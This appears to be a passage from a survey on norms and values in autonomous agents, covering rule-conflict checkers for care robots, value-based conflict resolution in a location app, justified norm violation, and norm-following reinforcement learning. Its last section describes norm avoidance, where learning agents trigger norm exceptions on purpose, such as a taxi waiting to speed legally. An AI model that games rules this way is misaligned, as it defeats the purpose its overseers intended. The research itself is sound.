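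Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find, because the solver has to show that no continuation works. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues look for an action that the robot must take within a certain period but that other rules forbid for the whole of that period, much like the comparison of *a* + 2 with *b*. Any conflict this finds is real, but the search misses conflicts in which no single response is blocked. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) recommends the simpler approach of translating the rules into classical logic, so that an agent can use ordinary logic software both to check the rules and to reason with them.

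### How well the checkers work

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems, including a care robot, a drone that looks after forests and a program that checks data-processing agreements. Eight specialists and engineers wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them. All eight were co-authors of the 2024 paper, though they had not developed the checker. The checker found 62 problems. The later paper *LEGOS-SLEEC* also gives 233 rules but only 40 problems, without explaining the difference. On either count, the rule-writers' review had missed many problems. Feng and colleagues did not compare the checker with earlier tools, because those define conflicts and redundancies differently.

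People also have to understand the reports. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed every sensor reading at every moment. In one case it showed 21 readings, of which people needed only one. A new version shows only the readings that the conflicting rules mention. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved one conflict with the old version and another with the new one. All four were faster with the new version, by 23% to 60%. But each person's two conflicts came from different systems, so some of the gain may reflect an easier conflict. The new reports were less helpful for insufficient rules. They list the rules that might need changing, and people found a list of three rules useful but not a list of nine.

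Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a large language model to explain conflicts. A model checker reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks, which is hard for a lawyer to understand. Their tool gives the language model this string, the rules, their formal meaning and a description of the system. The language model returns a plain-language explanation and two suggested repairs.

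Two small groups, with experts in law, ethics and psychology, tried to repair sets of four rules in which the researchers had planted errors. Each group worked on one system with the language model and then on the other without it, with up to 25 minutes for each.

| System | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 4 of 4 resolved in 12.5 minutes, 4 attempts | 2 of 4 resolved when time ran out, 6 attempts |
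| Forest drone | 4 of 4 resolved in 25 minutes, 6 attempts | 2 of 4 resolved when time ran out, 8 attempts |

The result is promising, but the study was very small. Both groups used the language model first, so tiredness may have slowed them later, although practice should have helped. Some of the model's suggestions also contained syntax errors.

The study counted a conflict as resolved once the rules were consistent, which is a low standard. The tool can suggest removing a rule to repair a conflict. Deleting R3's ban on calls would end the clash with R2, but the robot would then ignore people's refusals of help. A team that records the goal behind each rule, as in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, is more likely to notice such a problem.

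### Using a person's values to choose between norms

An app on a child's phone has to resolve conflicts between norms immediately, possibly including norms the family added that morning, whereas a design team can discuss a conflict before anyone builds the robot. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) tested whether an app could choose the norm that better fits its user's values.

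In their location app, one person sends a request such as "I want Mary to share her location with me if she is at the park." If Mary accepts, she becomes the debtor of a commitment to the person who asked. A request can also ask her not to share, or can concern receiving locations. Two commitments C₁ and C₂ conflict if and only if all of these hold:

1. C₁ and C₂ have the same debtor.
2. One is an obligation and the other a prohibition.
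3. They concern the same action, either sharing or receiving a location.
4. At least one third party, meaning a person with whom the debtor shares or from whom the debtor receives, appears in both.
5. Their conditions overlap. Two places overlap if they are the same place, and two periods overlap if they have some time in common. A place and a period always overlap, because the person might be there then.

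This definition covers direct conflicts but misses some others. If Mary must share her location with Paul, and Paul must not receive Mary's location, they can't both comply, but the definition misses this conflict because the debtors and the actions differ. It also treats places with different names as separate, so a norm about the park never counts as conflicting with one about the playground inside it.

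To choose between conflicting commitments, the app uses value profiles. A profile divides a total of 1 among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. Each user has a general profile, which shows how important the values are to that user, and each commitment has a profile showing how far it promotes them. For each value, the model calculates:

`prediction = |C₂'s number − general number| − |C₁'s number − general number|`

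A positive result favours C₁, whose number is closer to the user's general one. Kayal and colleagues give this example:

| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General profile | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

(They print +0.2 for safety, but |0.5 − 0.3| − |0.2 − 0.3| is 0.1.)

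The safety column shows a weakness in the model. Safety is this user's most important value, and C₂ does much more for it than C₁. Yet safety counts in favour of C₁, because C₁'s 0.2 is closer than C₂'s 0.5 to the user's 0.3. The model scores a commitment by how closely it matches the user's profile, rather than by how well it serves the user's values. Multiplying each commitment's numbers by the user's and adding the products would give 0.21 for C₁ and 0.23 for C₂, and so favour C₂.

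### What 396 people preferred

Kayal and colleagues tested the model online with 396 adults from English-speaking countries, 156 of whom were guardians of children. Each played either a parent or an eight-year-old child, drew a general value profile as a pie chart, and worked through eight short scenarios. In one, Paul wants to know when his daughter Mary arrives at the park. In the next, he has a meeting from three to five and doesn't want to receive her location during it. Participants wrote a request for each scenario and drew a pie chart of the values it supported. If two requests in a row conflicted, they moved a slider to show which one they preferred. The study produced 1,067 conflicts.

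People preferred the newer commitment in 65.5% of conflicts, which supports the app's existing rule of following the most recent one. They preferred the obligation in 62.9%. Kayal and colleagues then fitted statistical models with different combinations of information, all of which included the order of the commitments and an adjustment for each participant. They tried commitment profiles based on each participant's own pie charts and profiles averaged over all participants.

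| Information added to order | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.4% |
| Own profiles | 72.3% |
| Averaged profiles | 74.4% |
| Both kinds of profile | 75.1% |
| Norm type (obligation or prohibition) | 77.6% |
| Norm type and own profiles | 77.8% |
| Norm type and averaged profiles | 77.0% |
| Norm type and both kinds of profile | 77.9% |

Values clearly help when an app's only other information is which commitment is newer. But norm type helps more, and an app can read it directly from the commitment. Once a model includes norm type, adding both kinds of profile raises the score by 0.3 percentage points, or about three conflicts out of 1,067. The improvement in the model's fit is statistically significant but small. Few families would draw a pie chart for every commitment for such a small gain, and they might not need to, since averaged commitment profiles worked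 at least as well as people's own.

Values may still matter in these conflicts. In this app, an obligation means that somebody shares or receives a location, which usually serves safety, while a prohibition usually protects privacy or peace and quiet, so the norm type may already contain much of the information about values. People also couldn't use the pie charts to show that a commitment harms a value, because the smallest possible slice is zero. This may be why the privacy numbers did not significantly predict people's preferences in any of the models.

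The study also left out conflicts between a child's wishes and a parent's, where values probably matter most, because the same participant made both requests. The participants were adults playing roles. The newer commitment was always on the right of the slider, which may have made it look more attractive. Kayal and colleagues describe no test on new conflicts, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

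Even at 77.9% accuracy, an app would choose the wrong commitment in more than one conflict in five. That seems too often for the app to decide without asking when a child's location is involved. It could suggest an answer and ask the user to confirm it, at least the first time a conflict comes up. Kayal and colleagues doubt that users would easily accept an app that settles their conflicts automatically.

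### Treating later statements as exceptions

People rarely state a norm with all its exceptions, and usually add exceptions as their lives change. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* develops the calculus of Olson and colleagues into a method for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. The agent keeps every statement and works out what is allowed before each action, so nobody has to edit old norms.

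For sensitive matters such as medical records, the agent assumes that whatever the user has not permitted is forbidden. A permission then applies unless a later ban covers everything the permission covers, or a ban made at any time covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers. These rules have the following results for the user called Karli.

| Karli's statements | What the agent may do |
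|---|---|
| She forbids sharing her medical records, then allows telling her husband her prescriptions | Tell her husband her prescriptions, and share nothing else |
| She requires sharing her health conditions with her children, then forbids sharing her medical records | Share nothing |
| She allows sharing her records and forbids telling her husband her prescriptions, in either order | Share the records, but not the prescriptions with her husband |
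| She allows sharing her records and forbids upsetting her husband, in either order | Share the records unless that would upset him |

The second row is risky because Karli may have been thinking of her employer when she said not to share her records, but her children lose access too. Lex specialis would have kept the exception for them. Wrongly withholding medical records is often safer than wrongly sharing them, but not if her children need to tell a paramedic about her condition.

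The method also turns every obligation into a permission. When Karli says that the agent must inform her children, the agent is permitted to inform them but not required to. This makes conflicts easy to resolve, because an agent can always comply with permissions and prohibitions by doing nothing. It would be a poor method for the care robot, because doing nothing during a fire is dangerous. R2 would only permit the call, and whether R3 cancelled that permission would depend on which rule someone had entered last.

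The researchers proved that the method never labels an act both permissible and impermissible, and tested it in a chat program called SocialBot. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every combination of the conflicts, preferences and questions they considered. It handled only one kind of act, sharing what someone likes, and used only the norms of the person whose information would be shared.

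The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves, so the perfect score shows that the program follows their rules, not that the rules match what people mean. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers count "I can't say" as the correct answer, but another listener might think that Plato had changed his mind about juice.

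## Conflicts between an agent's values and its norms

Even if all of an agent's norms are compatible with each other, complying with one of them may work against a value that matters to the agent, usually a value of the person it represents. This can happen even when the norms are derived from values, because those values may be somebody else's. Suppose a hospital and a government agency agree through Nova that an officer with a case may read patients' records. The norm serves national security, and the hospital's agent has to share the records although it ranks privacy higher.

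In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) model Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant grows food all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant lets the grasshopper starve. They give this society two norms: nobody may play in summer, and nobody may give food to those who did. The ban on giving food promotes justice, since without it people could live off others' work. But the father in the parable of the Prodigal Son, who takes back a son who wasted his inheritance, ranks mercy above justice. In the ant's society, the ban would conflict with his values, even though justice is a respectable reason for it.

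Agents can also copy norms from each other without adopting the values behind them. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who works overtime because others do, against their own values. Norms also go out of date. A rule that a child's phone must share her location all afternoon may suit the whole family when she is seven, but the rule may still be in the app when she is thirteen and cares much more about independence.

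### Flagging a conflict

The simplest test compares each norm with the values that its action affects. Figueiredo and da Silva (2014), in *An Algorithm to Identify Conflicts Between Norms and Values*, proposed such a test for agents to use while they are running. In Nova's notation, where `pro` and `dem` mark what promotes or demotes a value, the basic version has two rules:

- flag an obligation to do *a* if `dem(a, v)` holds for a highly ranked value *v*;
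- flag a prohibition on *a* if `pro(a, v)` holds for a highly ranked value *v*.

A bare permission never raises a flag, because the agent can decline to use it.

Suppose the thirteen-year-old ranks independence first, friendship second and safety third, and her agent counts the top two as highly ranked. Her parents, who put safety first, wrote the norms.

| Norm | Entries in her ontology | Result |
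|---|---|---|
| She must share her location on the way home | `dem(share_location, independence)`, `pro(share_location, safety)` | flag |
| She must not stop at the skate park | `pro(visit_skate_park, friendship)` | flag |
| She must message a parent when she gets home | `pro(message_on_arrival, safety)` | no flag |

The test finds the two norms she would probably complain about, but it has no entry for side effects. If her parents let her walk home alone only because the app shares her location, then sharing gives her more independence than it takes away, and the first flag is misleading. Sharing may also affect a friend's privacy by revealing whom she is visiting. As in Nova, the entries also ignore context, so they are the same on a bright afternoon as on a dark winter road. Figueiredo and da Silva leave out how strongly an action promotes a value, which they call an open question in psychology,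 and the indirect effects that promoting one value has on others.

### Deciding whether to comply

A flag signals a problem but doesn't determine what the agent should do. In *Uma Proposta de Resolução de Conflitos entre Normas e Valores*, Santos and Figueiredo extend the test with a score. For an obligation, the agent adds up the importance of the values that the action promotes and subtracts the importance of those it demotes. For a prohibition, it reverses the signs. The agent complies if the result is zero or more.

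An obligation to do something that can be done in several ways conflicts with an agent's values only if every way demotes an important value, because otherwise the agent can choose one that doesn't. A prohibition on such an action conflicts if even one of the ways promotes an important value. When an action has parts that the agent must perform together, an obligation to do it conflicts if any part demotes an important value.

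One example is a team of robots that search rubble for injured people. A norm forbids them to switch off any module during a mission. Switching off a module saves power, but switching off the lights demotes security, switching off the sensors demotes efficiency, and switching off communication demotes both security and cooperation. Robot 1 gives power an importance of 2, security 3, efficiency 4 and cooperation 2. Robot 2 gives power 3, security 2, efficiency 2 and cooperation 0.

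| Module | Robot 1's score for the ban | Robot 2's score for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Sensors | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Communication | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 |
| Highest score | 3, so it complies | −1, so it violates the norm |

Taking the highest score is right for an obligation, where the agent chooses the best way to comply, but wrong for a prohibition, because a robot that breaks the ban would choose to switch off the module with the lowest score. If Robot 1 gave security an importance of 1, its scores would be −1, 2 and 1. The algorithm would choose compliance because of the 2, although switching off only the lights would serve the robot's values better. The mistake doesn't change the result in the original example because the highest and lowest scores have the same sign for both robots.

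The importance numbers are also fixed, so Robot 2 would switch off a module as readily with a full battery as with an empty one. The norm adds nothing to the score, so a robot will violate it if its values favour doing so by even a single point. Santos and Figueiredo plan to add rewards and punishments, which would give the robot a reason to comply, though only a self-interested one.

### Value-norm equilibrium

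If a norm keeps conflicting with many agents' values, the norm may be at fault. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, look at the whole system of people, organisations and software agents. The system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with the values of its actors (each a person together with their agent), so that actors can follow both. The researchers don't require perfect alignment, and think some disobedience may be good for a system. They also don't expect equilibrium to last, since people come and go and circumstances change.

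They list six kinds of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic:

| What is misaligned | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's actions and own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's actions and society's norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and society's norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
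| Society's norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlives the pandemic |
| Society's norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Only two of these rows show a direct conflict between a norm and a value, but the rows are connected. Someone who objects to mandatory vaccination can either get vaccinated and act against their values, or refuse and violate the norm. An authority that counts only violations will miss the people who got vaccinated despite their objections.

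Ajmeri and colleagues propose two remedies. In norm revision, the organisation changes the norm. In value reflection, an actor reconsiders how it ranks its values or notices a preference it hadn't been aware of. They want both, because an organisation whose members never reflect would have to keep adjusting its norms to passing demands or make them ever more rigid and complicated.

The danger of value reflection is that a system can reach equilibrium by changing the values to fit a bad norm. Equilibrium measures agreement, and people can come to agree with a norm because they have lived under it for years. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, and want the agent to consult its user "when necessary". But if an agent represents someone, it seems always necessary to consult them about a change in their own values.

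The remedies depend on measurements that Ajmeri and colleagues say nobody has. Existing measures cover how often agents comply and what enforcement costs. They don't distinguish agents that comply because they accept a norm from those that comply because they fear the sanction, and they don't track misalignment over time. Ajmeri and colleagues also say there are no measures of how far norms promote or demote values, which seems too strong, since Montes and Sierra's alignment score measures this for a simulated society. Ajmeri and colleagues want indices for single actors, for groups and for trends, built from signs such as complaints, falling trust and repeated violations, since a single violation may be noise. They also want to know how much misalignment it takes before people abandon a norm, or before a norm changes what people value.

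All of this is a research agenda that came out of a working group at a mid-2025 seminar (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2025, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*). It appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and it contains no experiments and no formula for any of the indices.

### When breaking a norm is justified

An agent may have to act before anyone has time to revise a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that an agent must therefore be able to violate norms, and that it needs values to know when. They adapt an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that keeps vehicles out of a park. If the authorities enforce the rule with bollards and someone has a heart attack in the park, the ambulance can't get in. The rule is meant to keep people in the park safe, but enforcing it in this case puts one of them in danger.

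In one method, the agent models the situation as a set of states and the moves between them, and labels each move with the values it promotes or demotes. The labels supply arguments for and against each action. One argument's attack on another succeeds only if the agent ranks the attacking argument's value at least as high as the other's, so agents with different rankings can reach different decisions from the same facts.

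One example involves a driver in Britain, where the norm is to keep left. A stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane, and another car is coming the other way. Both cars could stop safely. The values are each driver's progress and safety, and pedestrians' safety.

| Driver's move | Keeps left? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on or slow down | yes | The car hits the obstacle, which demotes the driver's safety and progress |
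| Stop | yes | Only the driver's own progress suffers |
| Move to the right-hand lane | no | If the other car stops, only its progress suffers. If it carries on, the cars crash head-on |
| Mount the pavement | no | The car may hit pedestrians |

Suppose a norm requires drivers to keep to the left, but an obstacle blocks the lane. If a car is coming the other way, a driver who ranks safety above progress will stop, and only a reckless one will pull out and hope that the other car brakes. If no car is coming, moving to the right is safe, so the driver should break the norm. The driver's values also determine *how* to break it, because mounting the pavement would get past the obstacle too but might endanger pedestrians.

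The parked car is a weaker example than the ambulance because it is easy to foresee. A rule-writer could easily add "unless the lane is blocked and the other one is clear", as in a SLEEC rule. The argument for values has to rest on situations that the rule-writer did not foresee. But the agent reasons from a model of the situation, so if nobody foresaw the heart attack, it has to work out for itself that an ambulance would help and that the bollards are in the way before it can apply its values.

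Bench-Capon and Modgil don't want agents to reason like this all the time. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people think hard about a moral question and then keep the answer in a simple form they can reuse. A norm stores the result of earlier thinking. When an agent finds a good reason to break a norm, it can store the new case as an exception.

### The worry that anything goes

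An agent that is allowed to break norms for the sake of its values seems able to excuse any violation. For example, a driver who cares enough about making progress can justify overtaking on a blind bend.

Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that only some rankings of values are morally acceptable. If the ant has hired the grasshopper to sing and has food to spare, no acceptable ranking justifies refusing to pay. But if the harvest fails and paying would starve the ant, either choice is defensible. Designers can look for acceptable rankings in court decisions, which often reveal how judges rank values, and in stories such as fables, which people tell to recommend a ranking. They could also require that an agent never put a minor value of its own above a more important value of someone else.

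Learning a ranking of values from court decisions narrows an agent's range of excuses, but courts are an uneven guide. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention in *When and How to Violate Norms* that Victorian England transported people for stealing food. An agent that learned its ranking from those courts would put property above the lives of the hungry. An agent can also keep its ranking and change the label that says which value an action promotes. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant's refusal to share food first seems to put its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which Bench-Capon and Modgil call selfish. They then relabel the refusal as promoting justice, which makes it defensible. They have a good reason for the new label, but an agent looking for an excuse could relabel an action for a bad reason. So people need to be able to challenge the labels as well as the ranking.

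Punishing violations doesn't solve the problem either. A penalty discourages justified violations as well as unjustified ones, while weak enforcement tempts agents to break norms for no good reason. The enforcer could waive the penalty for justified violations, but that requires the enforcer to agree that they were justified, and Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that Gandhi's and Mandela's opponents did not.

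A more promising reply is to make agents answer for each violation afterwards. De Vos and colleagues suggest that an agent might justify a deviation by showing that the formal policy left out something the informal policy behind it allows. The ambulance driver can do this by pointing to the purpose of the park rule. The driver on the blind bend can't, because the rule about keeping left exists to prevent what he is risking. This defence only works for violations that serve the norm's own purpose, so a dissident who rejects that purpose would need a different one. For software agents, it seems reasonable to start by allowing only violations that serve the norm's purpose.

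### Weighing values against norms in a bargaining game

Between always complying and reasoning from scratch, an agent can give its values and the norms a weight each. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues built such a model for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Here a "norm" is what other players seem to expect, not a rule that somebody laid down. The sum is 1,000, and the proposer's demand is:

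`demand = w × (demand its values favour) + (1 − w) × (demand the norm suggests)`

The values are wealth and fairness. The proposer estimates the norm as the midpoint between the highest demand it has seen accepted and the lowest it has seen rejected. Suppose a proposer cares only about fairness, so its values alone would lead it to demand 500. If it has seen a demand of 600 accepted and one of 700 rejected, it estimates the norm as 650. It demands 575 if the weight *w* on its values is 0.5, and 515 if *w* is 0.9.

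The printed version has two errors. The formula for choosing a demand based on an agent's values favours demands further from an equal split, so every agent would demand the whole 1,000, however much it cared about fairness. The paper also reports an average *w* of −0.6, although *w* must lie between 0 and 1. It reports an average of 0.5 for the other parameter, the preference for wealth over fairness. These averages are probably swapped, in which case the agents that best match people weigh values and norms about equally.

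Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compared the model with 5,950 demands and replies from experiments with people and found that the match was good at first and then got worse. In the first round, people demanded 562 on average and the simulated agents 558. By the tenth round, the averages had risen to 584 for people and 647 for the agents. One reason may be that an agent that has seen only acceptances takes the norm to be halfway between its highest accepted demand and the whole sum, so after a single accepted demand of 560 it infers a norm of 780.

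They then asked whether an observer could work out an agent's preferences from its demands. After ten rounds of a simulated game, only 57% of cases had a single best explanation, even though the observer knew the formula. Adding about two hypothetical questions per agent, such as what it would have demanded if an earlier offer had failed, raised this to 84%. They did not test the questions on people, who may not remember what they thought the norm was in an earlier round.

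If an agent's values and a norm recommend the same demand, the agent will make that demand whatever weight it gives to each, so an observer cannot tell which one it follows. To find out whether an agent will keep a norm under pressure, the observer therefore has to watch or question it in cases where the norm conflicts with its values.

### Whether agents need norms at all

An agent without norms can't have this kind of conflict. In Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, a robot that looks after an elderly person chooses meals directly from the person's values. Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The robot chooses the plan that leaves the smallest total shortfall:

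`sum over all values of: salience × max(target − level, 0)²`

Salience is how much a value matters for the task at hand. Squaring makes one large shortfall count more than several small ones, and a value that has reached its target stops counting. The robot can fetch the local pizza on foot or by car. The options change the levels as follows, with the figures for the local pizza averaged over good and bad weather.

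| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot orders the local pizza when every value has a target of 100 and equal salience, and the current levels are 110, 50, 80 and 20. But their formula gives the frozen meal, which has a lower total than the local pizza (6,554 against 9,521). Desire is already above its target, so the extra pleasure of pizza adds nothing, and the frozen meal is better for the other three values. Other settings lead to other meals, such as toast when wealth matters far more than anything else.

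This approach is attractive because a few values can guide many kinds of decision. Someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat cake on their birthday, but the same concern for health is a reason to walk to the shop to buy it. Writing rules for every such combination would be impractical, and a user may find it easier to predict a robot with a few stable priorities than one with hundreds of rules. Cranefield and colleagues have tried only this one scenario, without users, and have not yet built the explanations that they expect values to make possible. They also accept that people base many decisions on norms, and often choose those norms because of their values.

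Values can't completely replace norms. In driving, for example, safety and progress don't determine which side of the road a car should use, because left and right are equally good as long as everyone chooses the same one. A car that reasoned only from values would have to find out which side the others use, and would then be following a norm. People can also rely on norms more than on a weighted sum of values. If a hospital is forbidden to disclose a patient's records, she can make plans based on that prohibition and complain if the hospital breaks it. If the hospital's agent merely gives privacy a high weight, it could disclose her records when other considerations outweigh privacy.

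Norms are also easier to check than values. A team can search a set of rules for conflicts before anyone uses the robot, and a lawyer can object to a particular rule, but it is harder to object to the number 20 beside "desire". If the robot has misjudged its user's values, as the ultimatum game suggests it easily could, the mistake will affect every decision it makes, but a rule against serving anything she is allergic to holds whatever the robot believes about her priorities.

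The case seems stronger for keeping norms wherever other people depend on them or a mistake could do serious harm, and using values to choose among the options the norms leave open. The meal robot could start with a short list of prohibitions from the user's doctor and use the value calculation to choose among the remaining meals. If the prohibitions ruled out everything in the kitchen, the robot should ask someone before breaking any of them.

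## Whether derived norms change what agents do

A patient can rely on a ban on disclosing her records only if the ban affects what the hospital's agent does. Much of the research on deriving norms stops before examining whether the norms affect what agents do. The Nova experiment, for example, ended when the negotiations ended.

People who ask whether a norm works may be asking any of three things:

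1. Does the agent comply with the norm?
2. Would the agent have acted differently without it?
3. Does complying serve the value that the norm came from?

Suppose a norm requires an app to share a girl's location when she is at the park, and the app does so on every visit. If the manufacturer set it to share her location everywhere, it would have sent the same messages without the norm. Even if the norm does change what the app does, the girl is no safer unless a parent reads the messages and can act on them.

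A log of the agent's behaviour is enough to tell whether it complies with a norm. Telling whether the norm changed its behaviour needs a comparison with the same agent in the same situations without the norm. Telling whether the norm serves the value it was derived from needs some measure of the value itself, because a count of violations only measures compliance.

### Proving that a care robot keeps its rules

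Compliance is the easiest of the three to establish, and for some designs engineers can prove it. In the SLEEC process, they first build the rules into the robot by labeling cases in its training data that keep or break them, such as responses to a fall with and without the person's assent. They also add guardrails, separate checks that monitor the robot's decisions and restrict its actions when a rule applies. Because the guardrails are separate, a team can change a rule about consent without retraining the whole robot.

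To verify the design, engineers draw it in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The toolkit that finds conflicts between pairs of rules can then check the design for sequences of events that break a rule. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their care robot that finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. Rule R3 gives the robot four minutes to call for help after a fall if the person assents. The checker finds this sequence:

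1. The robot tells the person that it is mealtime and starts fetching the ingredients.
2. The person falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass before the robot registers the person's assent and calls for help.

The call comes after five minutes, so the team has to change the design. Once a design passes, existing tools can turn the diagram into code for a simulation or a real robot.

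The example is also relevant to the second question, because R3 gives the team its reason to reject the slower design. But the flawed design is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often real designs would break their rules if nobody checked them.

Proving that a robot complies with a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Under the original R3, a robot that left an unconscious person on the floor for four minutes would have passed the check. The proof also starts from the event HumanOnFloor, which the robot's perception software has to report. If the software misses a fall, the event never occurs and the robot breaks no rule. Calinescu and colleagues list linking such abstract events to a robot's low-level actions as an open problem. Timing is another, because a person's consent may last for weeks while the robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

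### Paying an agent to follow norms

Some agents learn how to behave through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) makes this reward depend on the agent's record of following norms.

HAVA uses two sets of norms. One contains written safety rules and laws. The agent can't break these, because the system replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The other contains unwritten social norms, which a program learns from examples of behaviour. The agent can break these, but its reputation, a number *w* between 0 and 1, then falls. At each step the system does the following:

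1. It measures how far the agent's action is from the nearest action that each set of norms allows. It gives each distance a score, from 1 for no distance down to 0 at a chosen tolerance.
2. It takes the lower of the two scores, δ.
3. It updates the reputation: `new w = min(w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ)`.
4. It multiplies a positive reward by the new *w*, and a negative one by 2 minus the new *w*.

A violation therefore lowers an agent's reputation at once, while compliance restores it gradually, at a rate set by α. With α at 10, an agent whose reputation has dropped to 0 returns to 1 in four compliant steps, passing through 0.001, 0.012 and 0.13. With α at 0.1, it takes 45 steps.

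Varys and colleagues first try this on a small grid. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and there is a social norm against walking on the lawn. The table gives the value of three routes, with later rewards discounted slightly.

| α | Steps to recover | Straight across the lawn | Over less of the lawn | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
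| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

In the first row, the best route still crosses the lawn even though the norm is in force. Without the norm, that route would be worth about 90, so the norm lowers its value by about 4 points without changing what the agent does. The agent can walk on the grass early, comply for four steps, and arrive with its reputation restored. Going around the lawn is best only in the last row. A designer who added the norm without comparing the routes could easily believe that it was working.

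The main experiment simulates a road junction where the agent drives from west to east, gets more reward the faster it goes, and must give way to a vehicle coming from the north. The written norms are the speed limit of 50 km/h and the priority rules. The social norms cover how people speed up and slow down, and come from simulated human drivers. Varys and colleagues also trained agents with only one of these two sets of norms.

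| Driver | Finishing time (steps) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Stop for the other vehicle |
| Both sets of norms, α = 0.1 | 225 | Stops for about as long as the humans |
| Both sets, α = 0.5 or 10 | about 200 | Crosses too fast |
| Written norms only | 150 | Accelerates hard to avoid having to stop |
| Social norms only | about 160 | Starts like a human, then crosses without giving way |

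Removing the social norms takes more than seven seconds off the crossing, which is good evidence that they change the agent's driving. But when Varys and colleagues removed the written norms, they also switched off the simulator's safety checks, so the last row shows what those checks prevent, not whether the agent had learned to follow the norms.

Whether the norms serve any value is harder to judge. Where the two sets of norms agree, Varys and colleagues call an agent value-aligned if a statistical test can't distinguish its behaviour from the human data. HAVA passes this test (p = 0.42), with speeds that differ from the human range by 0.8 km/h on average. But the "humans" are programs, some of which break the speed limit, and they follow the same standard model of driving that the safety rules come from. The test measures how closely HAVA resembles these programs, not whether anyone at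 the junction is safer or less alarmed. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA can't tell a considerate habit from an antisocial one if both are legal and both occur in the data.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

HAVA lets an agent trade off social norms against reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Alcaraz, describes a stricter approach. The agent learns to estimate both the reward and the norm violations that each action will lead to. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of those, so it never accepts more expected violations in exchange for more reward.

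Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. The last two norms have exceptions, which the program derives from arguments attributed to a taxi company and the police. The taxi may speed when it is late, for example, and it counts as late if it is carrying a passenger in the evening.

After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 points without breaking a norm, close to the maximum of 79. Alcaraz then removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty. The taxi reached the new maximum of 140.5, again without a violation, but it waited until evening to collect its passenger because it could speed legally then.

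A fast move loses 0.5 points and a slow one loses 1. The score implies nine fast moves, so the taxi waited for hours to save only 4.5 points. The taxi lost nothing by waiting, because waiting carried no penalty and the number of violations was zero either way.

The taxi complied with the norm, but the norm failed because an exception for late taxis makes sense only when drivers don't make themselves late on purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In another example, an agent playing a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost right next to it in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent benefits from seeking out orange ghosts.

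An agent could exploit any norm that has an exception it can trigger itself. For example, the care robot's rule R1 lets it postpone a mealtime reminder if the person is busy. A learning robot that received more reward for postponing could start a conversation just before lunch to keep the person busy.

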